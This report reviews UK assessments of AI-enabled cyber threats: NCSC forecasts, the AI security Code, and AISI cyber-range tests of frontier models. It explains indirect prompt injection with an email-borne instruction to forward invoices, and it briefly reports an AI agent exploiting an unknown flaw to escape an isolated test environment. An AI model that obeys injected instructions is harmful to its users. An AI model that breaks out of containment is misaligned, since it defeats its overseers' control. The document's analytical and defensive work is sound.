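# UK government assessments of AI-enabled cyber threats and what they imply for protecting AI models

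## The UK bodies, their documents and what protecting a model means

Since late 2023 the British government has worked on two questions about AI and computer security: how much AI helps attackers break into computer systems, and how to protect AI systems from attackers. Separate teams address them in separate documents. The questions overlap for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Once a model can find and exploit software flaws, it matters who can run it and under what restrictions.

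Most frontier developers, the companies that train such models, are headquartered in the United States or China. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this puts them outside the UK's jurisdiction.

### Four bodies and their powers

Four bodies produced most of the documents that matter here. None of them regulates frontier developers.

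The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The government created it in 2016 from parts of GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, to act as the national technical authority on cyber security. The NCSC says it publishes guidance, studies the threat and helps organisations recover from attacks. In a 2018 brochure, it offered victims of cyber incidents free and confidential advice and told them, "We are not a regulator". The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets the NCSC disclose what it learns only where its own functions require it, so it cannot share information just because a regulator's functions require it. A developer that reported an intrusion to the NCSC would therefore not be reporting it to a regulator.

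The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made AI policy until the summer of 2026. It consulted on security rules for AI, published them and housed the government's AI research institute. On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister announced that DSIT would be broken up. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, and other ministries would take over telecoms, digital services and science. Most of the policy documents discussed in the following sections predate the change and carry DSIT's name.

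The research institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for it, called it the first state-backed organisation working on advanced AI safety in the public interest. AISI now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce them. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it has over a hundred technical experts. Much of their work is testing frontier models, often before release.

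Developers let AISI do this voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when it and the institute disagree about a risk.

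ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a European body, not a British one. It has over 950 members in more than 60 countries, according to ETSI's *About us*, and the European Union recognises it as one of its official standards organisations. The UK government took its AI security rules to ETSI to turn a national document into an international one.

### From Bletchley to December 2026

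- In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the promise and the risks of advanced AI. In the same month it launched the AI Safety Institute, and the NCSC published its *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which 19 international partners endorsed.
- On 24 January 2024 the NCSC published its first forecast of AI's effect on cyber attacks, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*.
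- From 15 May to 9 August 2024 DSIT asked for views on a code of practice for AI security and on a global standard to follow it. Four in five respondents backed the plan.
- On 31 January 2025 the government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from here on "the Code".
- In February 2025 ministers announced the AI Safety Institute's new name. The trade association techUK dates the institute's first research agenda under that name to 6 May, in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).
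- On 23 April 2025 ETSI (2025) announced TS 104 223, a technical specification with 13 principles for securing AI.
- On 7 May 2025 the NCSC published its second forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*.
- In December 2025 ETSI released EN 304 223, a European standard on the same subject. It builds on the Code and on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, as techUK explained in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.
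- On 29 January 2026 the government asked industry and academia how to protect the computing sites that hold advanced models, in *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026).
- On 7 September 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about a summer of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions.
- On 12 October 2026 ministers said they would explore strengthening a cyber security bill to cover AI risks, as the Cabinet Office reported in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).
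- On 18 November 2026 the Commons committee published its report, with a list of ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.
- On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, including a warning that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The committee's chair published an account of the exchange as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).
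- On 1 December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on two OpenAI models that had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. The NCSC's response that month carried the title *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Forecast, code, standard and statute

These documents differ a good deal in what they oblige anyone to do.

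The NCSC's two forecasts are intelligence assessments, which combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. The NCSC gives all its judgements in fixed phrases such as "highly likely", each of which stands for a range of probability on a scale called the probability yardstick. The assessments inform policymakers but place no duty on companies, and outsiders cannot check the classified evidence.

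The Code is voluntary, even though many of its provisions state what developers "shall" do, a word that creates a duty in ordinary legal drafting. The UK government defined "shall" here as marking "a requirement for the voluntary Code", so a company has to meet these provisions only if it wants to claim that it follows the Code. DSIT matched the vocabulary of standards bodies because it intended to take the text to ETSI.

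EN 304 223 is a technical standard that ranks above the specification of April 2025 because national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved it. CADE, a project on digital governance, describes this step as giving the standard stronger status and wider reach. Approval does not make it law. Compliance is normally voluntary unless a statute, a regulator or a contract requires it, and *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the catalogue entry for the document from Estonia's standards body EVS, lists no related directive or regulation. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, could require compliance in its contract.

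Only an act of Parliament would bind companies without their agreement, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The closest legislation in progress is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not become law by October 2026. Narayan said it would require organisations behind critical services, such as health, energy and transport, to manage cyber threats, including those that AI makes possible. He also said the government would consider whether a forthcoming statutory code of practice should cover autonomous AI systems in more detail.

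### Weights, safeguards and open-weight models

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The UK government defines weights as "the trained parameters that encode a model’s capabilities". They are stored as files on the company's servers. Anyone with the files, enough computing power and some ordinary software can run the model.

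The company's customers have no access to the files. They type requests into a website, or send them from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). This lets the company put safeguards between the model and its users. If a customer asks for a program to break into a hospital's network, the company has trained the model to refuse. If the model answers anyway, a separate filter may catch the reply, and staff who monitor accounts may notice a pattern of such requests and close the account. Safeguards can make a large difference to what a user gets out of a model, which is why AISI cautioned that its December 2026 results, from models with their cyber safeguards disabled, do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

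If an intruder copies the files, they get the model's full capability without the filter and the account monitoring, which stay on the company's servers. The refusals are copied too, because training put them into the weights, but the intruder can weaken or remove them with further training.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For safeguards, this has much the same effect as theft, because each person who downloads the weights decides which restrictions to keep. The Commons committee observed that such models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and that Chinese developers are producing more of them. Since a developer cannot recall copies that others already hold, protecting weights makes sense only for models whose weights are still secret.

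### Theft, subversion and misuse

When officials or companies talk about protecting a model, they may have any of three problems in mind.

Weight theft means copying a developer's weights without permission, either by breaking in from outside or with an insider's help. The model keeps working as before, so the developer may not notice. The people at risk are mostly third parties, whom the thief can attack with the stolen model. Defences are similar to those for any valuable secret, and include limiting who has access, strictly separating systems and closely monitoring large outward flows of data. In January 2026 the UK government listed model theft first among the things a successful attack could involve, and announced a joint programme of DSIT, AISI and the NCSC to develop better protection. The programme's ideas include cryptographic controls on copying weights and hardware that shields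 data even while a chip is processing it.

Subversion means making a deployed AI system work against the people who rely on it. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious material to a model's training data. Another is prompt injection, in which the attacker feeds instructions to a trained model. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are hidden in content the model processes, is harder to spot. For example, an AI office assistant might read an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month's invoices, and follow it. Subversion harms the system's owner and users, and the attacker does not need a copy of the weights. In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC judged that attackers can already use prompt injection and similar techniques to get into the wider systems connected to an AI system.

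Misuse occurs when a user gets the model to help with something its developer forbids, typically by disguising the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. The user needs only an ordinary account. In the same forecast, the NCSC judges that skilled criminals will "highly likely" concentrate on getting around safeguards on available models, and then sell the resulting tools to less skilled criminals as a service. The defence against misuse is the model's safeguards, because securing the server room doesn't stop someone who already has an account.

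Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It falls somewhere between theft and misuse. Someone sends a large number of questions through the API and trains their own model on the answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and the copy is usually partial, better at whatever the questions covered than at anything else. But as with theft, the copier ends up with a model of their own and chooses its safeguards. A developer could secure its weights perfectly and still have its model's capabilities copied. Developers can counter distillation at the point of access by limiting the number of requests, checking who is making them and considering what the answers give away. British officials have touched on the subject but said little about it. In the Code the UK government suggests limiting the rate of access to a model so that attackers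 find it harder to reverse engineer, and its January 2026 research list includes defences against "indirect extraction attempts".

By 2026 ministers were also worried about agents that cause harm with no attacker involved. In one of the summer's incidents, Narayan reported, an agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. Containing a model to protect the world from it is a separate problem from keeping outsiders away from its weights, although many of the tools are the same (isolation, monitoring, tight permissions).

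Most of what the UK has written about securing AI concerns subversion. The UK government cited three security risks to explain why AI needed its own code: data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and "model obfuscation", which the Code's glossary does not define. ETSI (2026) cited the same three when it announced the European standard. The Code mentions weights briefly, in a provision that also covers training data. The forecasts are mainly about attackers who use AI as a tool. The NCSC explicitly excluded threats to AI tools themselves from the first forecast, and the passages on attacks against AI systems in the second are also about subversion.

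This matters because growing offensive capability mainly affects the risks of theft and misuse. A model that can break into networks is worth stealing or tricking for that ability. Subversion depends much less on how well the target model can hack. For example, a shop's customer-service assistant with access to payment records is worth hijacking even if it cannot write attack code. There is some overlap, since attackers with better tools will find more flaws in all software, including AI systems, and an attacker who hijacks a highly capable agent could use it to attack the network around it. But a developer could follow good advice on poisoned data and prompt injection in full and still fail to protect its weights from a capable thief.

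## Capability uplift: what the NCSC forecast in 2024 and 2025

Both NCSC forecasts are about capability uplift, the improvement AI gives an attacker over what they could do without it. A chatbot that explains how to write a convincing scam email provides little uplift if a search engine turns up the same advice. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift against what people can already do with conventional tools. It proposes measuring uplift as a person's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so a ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference.

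A high ratio does not always mean a dangerous attacker. Suppose AI raises the number of victims from 10 to 50 for a novice who sends 10,000 scam emails, and from 200 to 400 for an experienced gang. The novice's uplift is 5 and the gang's is 2, but the gang still catches eight times as many people, and AI has given it 200 more victims compared with the novice's 40. So it matters that the NCSC describes some of the novices' gains as coming "from low base". If an attacker could not do the task at all before, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign in its own right, because AI has made someone a threat who was not one before.

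AI can also help attackers without making each attack more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability that it succeeds without. A criminal who uses AI to launch ten times as many attacks in a week, with the same success rate, has an efficacy uplift of 1 but does far more damage. The NCSC forecasts that attacks will become both more effective and more numerous.

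Neither NCSC paper quantifies uplift. Their grades, from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift", are analysts' judgements. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift with an experiment in which some people attempt a task with ordinary tools, others attempt it with AI, and the AI attempts it alone, but the NCSC reports no experiment of this kind.

### The probability yardstick

The NCSC is more exact about probability. Defence Intelligence, which serves the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, developed the original yardstick in the early 2000s. An updated form is now standard across the UK intelligence assessment community, as Defence Intelligence (2023) explained when readers of its updates on Ukraine wondered about phrases like "realistic possibility". The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for government analysts, maintains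 the scale. These are the ranges in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

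The gaps between the ranges are deliberate because, according to Defence Intelligence, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. PHIA gives a similar reason for using words. Most intelligence judgements, it says, do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is.

In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that AI would help unskilled criminals get into more systems, and that this "will likely contribute to the global ransomware threat" over the next two years. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%, which leaves at least a one in four chance that this would not happen. In its press release the same day, the NCSC dropped "likely" and said that the improved access "will contribute" to the threat. Anyone who read only the press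 release would have thought the NCSC was certain.

British analysts also distinguish probability from confidence. The yardstick gives the chance that a statement is true, while a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence describes how solid the basis for that estimate is. The rating depends on the quality of the analysts' information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. An analyst might call an event "highly likely" with low confidence, meaning that one new report could change the estimate. The two are easy to confuse, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of general-purpose AI, glosses an "almost certainly" from the NCSC as "95-100% confidence". The NCSC published no confidence ratings in either forecast, so readers know how probable it thought each outcome but not how easily new information might change that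 estimate.

The NCSC shows the probability scale once, near the top of each paper, and then uses the phrases alone, which makes them easier to misread. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a hypothetical intelligence assessment. Their interpretations agreed significantly better with NATO's official scale when the text gave numerical ranges, either alone or beside the words.

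### January 2024: better phishing for everyone

The first assessment covers the two years to about January 2026. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks in that period, mainly by improving techniques that attackers already used. Lindy Cameron, then the chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the NCSC's press release. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* had similarly forecast that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones.

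The most detailed part of the assessment is a table that grades uplift for three classes of attacker at five stages of an attack. For example, a gang that wants a manufacturer's designs might research the company's staff and servers (reconnaissance), then trick a payroll clerk into revealing a password (social engineering, whose most familiar form is phishing by email). It may also need malware, or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. From the clerk's laptop, the gang moves across the network to the server that holds the designs (lateral movement) and copies them out of the network (exfiltration).

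| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
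| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

From lowest to highest, the grades are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift, so "moderate uplift" is less than "uplift". The entry for highly capable states and malware differs from the rest because it gives the probability of uplift without grading its size.

The largest gain in the table is for novices, in social engineering. The NCSC reasons that generative AI can hold a convincing conversation with a victim or draft a fake document without the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often give phishing away. Novices used to make those mistakes most, and they can now use public models without building anything themselves. The NCSC warned that by 2025 people would find it difficult to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine, however well they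 understood security.

The NCSC expected AI to help every class of attacker with exfiltration, because it can quickly summarise large amounts of data and pick out what is worth stealing. The NCSC expected the smallest gains in lateral movement, which it grouped with developing malware and exploits and searching for new flaws as work that would continue to depend on human expertise.

The grades in the NCSC's table do not always match its text. In the text, the NCSC says that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement will "highly likely" go only to attackers who are already capable. Yet the table shows more uplift in malware and exploits for novices than for organised criminals. This may be because the table includes simple malware, which novices could get from a chatbot or buy from more skilled criminals, while the text is about advanced work, but the NCSC does not say so.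 The text also forecasts "moderate" uplift in social engineering and exfiltration for less capable states and most commercial hacking companies, while the table lists "uplift", which is a higher grade. The table is therefore best read as a rough ranking. Even the ranking by skill is open to question, since *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports no strong correlation in its risk models between attackers' capability and their efficacy uplift.

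The NCSC expected a lack of data, expertise and money to keep most attackers from advanced uses of AI. Its main example was malware that evades security filters, which it said AI could generate only if trained on good examples of exploits. It saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had large enough collections of these. It judged that sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to remain limited to well-resourced actors, and that the more advanced ones were "unlikely" to appear before 2025.

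The NCSC also described how these barriers could fall. Attackers could train models on the data they stole, which would make their next operations faster and more precise. Capable groups would "almost certainly" sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. According to National Crime Agency analysis cited in the NCSC's press release, criminals had already begun to offer generative AI as a service. The NCSC expected the barriers to hold in the short term, but saw a "realistic possibility", or slightly under even odds, that expertise, equipment and money would matter less over time.

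The NCSC based all of this on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the two years. It defines the term as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It said that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and for zero-day exploits, which use flaws that have no fix yet. The table shows little uplift, or only possible uplift, for skilled attackers in those areas, so the most reassuring part of the forecast depends on the assumption. It is also hard to tell when the assumption has failed, because models could become much better at finding software flaws through a series of ordinary releases, without any single one being seen as a breakthrough.

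### May 2025: the race to find and fix flaws

The second assessment looks ahead to 2027 and came out at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. McFadden (2025), the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, told the audience in *Cyber is a poster child for growth* that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment.

The focus of the NCSC's forecast has moved from attacks on people to attacks on software. The NCSC judged that the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development, which means using AI to find flaws in a system's code or configuration and then write code that uses them to break in. It treats flaws that have a fix separately from flaws that do not.

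When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists, and customers have to install the fix before someone attacks them. The NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further. A company that installs updates once a month would then spend most of the month exposed. The NCSC was especially concerned about critical national infrastructure, such as energy and transport, and about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It judged it "highly likely" that the threat to infrastructure and its suppliers would grow as a result.

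Zero-days are vulnerabilities with no update to install. The NCSC judged that AI would "highly likely" improve their discovery and exploitation by 2027, but only for the limited group of skilled actors who can fine-tune a model (train an existing one further for a particular purpose) or build their own system for the job. It expected most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It added that the release of capable open-source models "likely" makes it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for both defence and attack.

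AI also helps defenders, since a software maker can use it to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. But the NCSC saw only a "remote chance" (at most 5%) that access to AI for defence would be universal by 2027. It concluded that there would "almost certainly" be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. The two forecasts are consistent, because the first implies at least a 95% chance that someone will lack access. But it does not show how many will. The claim that a "large proportion" of systems will be more vulnerable needs further evidence about budgets, old equipment and staff, which the NCSC does not provide.

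In its best-known warning from 2025, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" (40% to 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". That estimate would not apply if defences improved in time, and the NCSC did not estimate how likely such a lag was. The title of its press release, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, includes neither the condition nor the probability.

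The NCSC was more cautious about automation. It judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely" to 2027. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, which is high for something that would let one operator run many advanced attacks at once. In the next sentence, the NCSC wrote that skilled actors "will need to remain in the loop" without giving a probability, so a reader could easily think it had ruled out full automation.

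The judgement also covers only attacks that are both advanced and fully automated, so a crude attack that runs by itself would not contradict it, nor would an advanced one in which a person approves a few steps. The NCSC expected that skilled attackers would "almost certainly" go on experimenting with automating parts of an attack, such as finding flaws or rapidly changing malware to avoid detection. It thought it "highly likely" that this mix of human and automated work would make attacks harder to identify and track unless defenders had effective AI of their own.

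The NCSC warned AI developers that "there is a risk" they will put an accelerated release schedule ahead of security in the rush to bring out a market-leading model. It said that weak encryption, poor protection of login credentials and the collection of extensive user data would also help attackers. "There is a risk" is not a phrase on the yardstick and could mean almost any probability. In its press release, however, the NCSC said developers "will almost certainly" prioritise speed over sufficient security. The stronger phrase may have come from the heading above the passage in the assessment, where "almost certainly" refers to attackers getting more opportunities if security is insufficient. The assessment gives no probability for how developers will behave, so it should not be quoted as a finding that they neglect security.

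### What moved between the two papers

The table below sets the main judgements side by side.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall threat | More volume and impact: almost certain | More frequency and intensity: almost certain |
| Main gain for attackers | Social engineering | Finding and exploiting software flaws: highly likely |
| Race to patch known flaws | AI makes it harder: highly likely | AI shortens the time available: almost certain |
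| Zero-days | Mentioned only as something a breakthrough could affect | Better discovery by skilled actors: highly likely |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | No forecast | Unlikely to 2027 |
| Most advanced uses | Limited to actors with data, expertise and money: highly likely | Only highly capable states get the full benefit in the near term |
| Novices | Significant uplift in social engineering, from a low base | Uplift in information gathering and disruption, from a low base |
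| Defenders | AI offsets some of the threat, to an unknown extent | Digital divide: almost certain |
| Surprises | Assumes no breakthrough in transformative AI | Technical surprise: likely |

The two forecasts differ most on vulnerability research. In 2024 the NCSC thought AI was "likely" to help with it by making existing methods more efficient, and expected any uplift to be limited. Sixteen months later it ranked vulnerability research first. The NCSC also changed its explanation for the race to patch. In 2024 it expected AI to speed up the search for unpatched machines, which is a form of reconnaissance. By 2025 it expected AI to improve the exploitation itself.

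The NCSC's 2025 assessment put less emphasis on data than its 2024 paper did. The 2024 paper attributed the barriers to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware primarily to data, which gives a state with a large store of malware a clear advantage. In 2025 the NCSC still listed good training data among the things a state needs for the most advanced operations, but it wrote much more about what attackers can do with models that other people have trained, by fine-tuning them, repurposing them or getting around their safeguards. This gives attackers more reason to want access to a good model, which matters for protecting model weights.

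Other judgements changed little. In both papers, the most capable states are best placed to use AI in advanced operations, skilled criminals sell tools to less skilled ones, and novices start from a low base. The NCSC still expected AI to improve existing techniques, and in 2025 it thought it "highly likely" that the increase in intrusions would come from this rather than from new kinds of threat. It first wrote of "a major step change" in December 2026, in the title of its response to that month's test results.

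In its 2024 paper, the NCSC assumed there would be no breakthroughs. In its 2025 paper, it said that "technical surprise is likely", which on the probability yardstick means a chance of 55% to 75%. It did not say what kind of surprise it meant or which judgements it would affect. If that is right, every other forecast in the 2025 paper, including the one on automation, is less stable than its wording implies.

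Some apparent changes between the assessments may only reflect the different periods they cover. The NCSC could have believed in 2024 both that advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025 and that better zero-day discovery was "highly likely" by 2027. It does not distinguish such differences from changes in its judgement. Under the common standards that PHIA (2025) published six weeks before the second assessment, analysts should state how their key judgements agree with or depart from earlier published ones. The NCSC wrote only that its new report "builds on" the old one. It also dropped the table of uplift, so readers cannot check whether, for example, it would have raised lateral movement above "minimal" in 2025.

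The second assessment also does not mention ransomware, which had been the headline in January 2024. The NCSC returned to the subject in November 2026, when it judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review*. The same month, the NCSC published the full successor to the two forecasts, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which also covers the period to 2028.

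### What the forecasts leave out

Both NCSC papers have a narrow scope. The 2024 paper does not cover threats to AI tools or the risks of building those tools into larger systems. The 2025 paper covers only cyber intrusion, so it excludes influence operations, such as the use of AI to spread propaganda.

Neither paper discusses the theft of model weights. The 2024 assessment covers stolen data at length, but as material that attackers can analyse or use for training. The 2025 assessment comes closer when it warns about rushed development and about stolen credentials for privileged accounts, which an intruder might well use to reach the weights. However, the harm it describes is a greater threat from "compromised or insecure systems". The NCSC also judged that AI would help with zero-day discovery only for actors able to fine-tune or build a suitable model, but it did not consider whether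 this limit would hold if someone stole a model that was already good at it. Both papers can therefore support a claim that AI helps attackers, but any conclusion about guarding weights needs further premises.

Readers also have to take the evidence on trust. Neither assessment has footnotes or describes individual cases, and the NCSC does not indicate which judgements come from classified intelligence and which from published research. PHIA's standards require analysts to keep a fully referenced version for audit, including important evidence that contradicts a judgement, but the audit takes place within government. Outside readers cannot tell whether a "highly likely" rests on a dozen observed operations or on an analyst's reasoning about where the technology is heading.

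Outsiders can compare the forecasts with events, though some judgements are easier to test than others. PHIA says a judgement should be open to empirical test and should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. The forecast on fully automated attacks has all three. The key judgement that AI will make "elements of" intrusion more effective would be very hard to refute, because improvement in a single element would make it true. The 2024 judgement that "AI lowers the barrier for novice cyber criminals" has no probability or timeframe.

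In 2024 the NCSC suggested a test of its own, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers have managed to harness AI. Such increases are weak evidence, because they can have many other causes, such as a new criminal business model or a war. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that incident reports and threat intelligence, the main sources on attackers' use of AI, are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

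A fully automated advanced attack before 2027 would not by itself show that the NCSC was wrong to call one "unlikely", since events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen. To show that its probabilities were too low, one would need to check many of its judgements and find that events it called "unlikely" happened more than 30% of the time.

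## How the forecasts compare with measured capability and observed attacks

Evidence on the NCSC's forecasts comes from tests and incident reports. Researchers test a model by giving it a target, often with its safeguards switched off, so they learn what it can do but not who will use it that way. Incident reports cover only the attacks that someone noticed. By December 2026, models in tests were doing work that the NCSC had expected to need skilled people until 2027. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported that autumn were fast, cheap and increasingly common, but they exploited old weaknesses.

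### The Last Ones

A model that solves isolated hacking puzzles may still fail to attack a network, where it has to keep track of what it has found and choose what to try next. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI arranged the network's weaknesses in a chain to guarantee a route to the goal.

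In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one model family, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI tested in May, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so the difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts.

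These success rates depend partly on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit.

AISI also sets shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. On the hardest set, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, Digital Today reported. One task required figuring out how a program works without its source code. GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours.

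The early ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for triggering alerts. The results therefore showed that models could chain together the steps of a long attack, but not that they could do so against a well-defended organisation.

### Zero Energy

AISI made its next ranges harder. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI left no deliberate way in, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness the designers had not planned.

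The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate areas for office work, management and research, protects its internal traffic, and runs software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research area.

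| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra completed only 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched the model.

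A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in twelve out of twelve attempts about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not prove that a model will always succeed. But even 78% would be far above the rates on The Last Ones seven months earlier, and Zero Energy is a much harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

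AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is more directly relevant to the NCSC's forecasts than the speed is, because in both papers the NCSC expected the hardest parts of an intrusion to depend on human expertise.

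### The limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI lists many limits in its technical report, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets most of them out. Several made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team or AI system responded to what it found.
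- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.
- One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important limit of AISI's tests. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a security team that noticed the activity in the third hour could have disconnected the machines involved. AISI's results do not show how often a model would finish before being cut off.

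The effect of the misconfigured router is harder to assess. It let the models skip a whole stage of the attack, so Zero Energy cannot show that they would have got through the outer defences. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same advantage, the misconfiguration alone did not make the range easy.

The simulated network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. A real network could therefore be easier or harder to attack. An attacker could deceive staff and exploit neglected servers, but would also have to navigate a much larger and messier network.

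Other limits suggest that the scores understate what is possible. AISI said that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. It tested the AI alone and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zero Energy therefore does not measure capability uplift in the sense of Vaccaro and colleagues, who would compare people working with and without AI.

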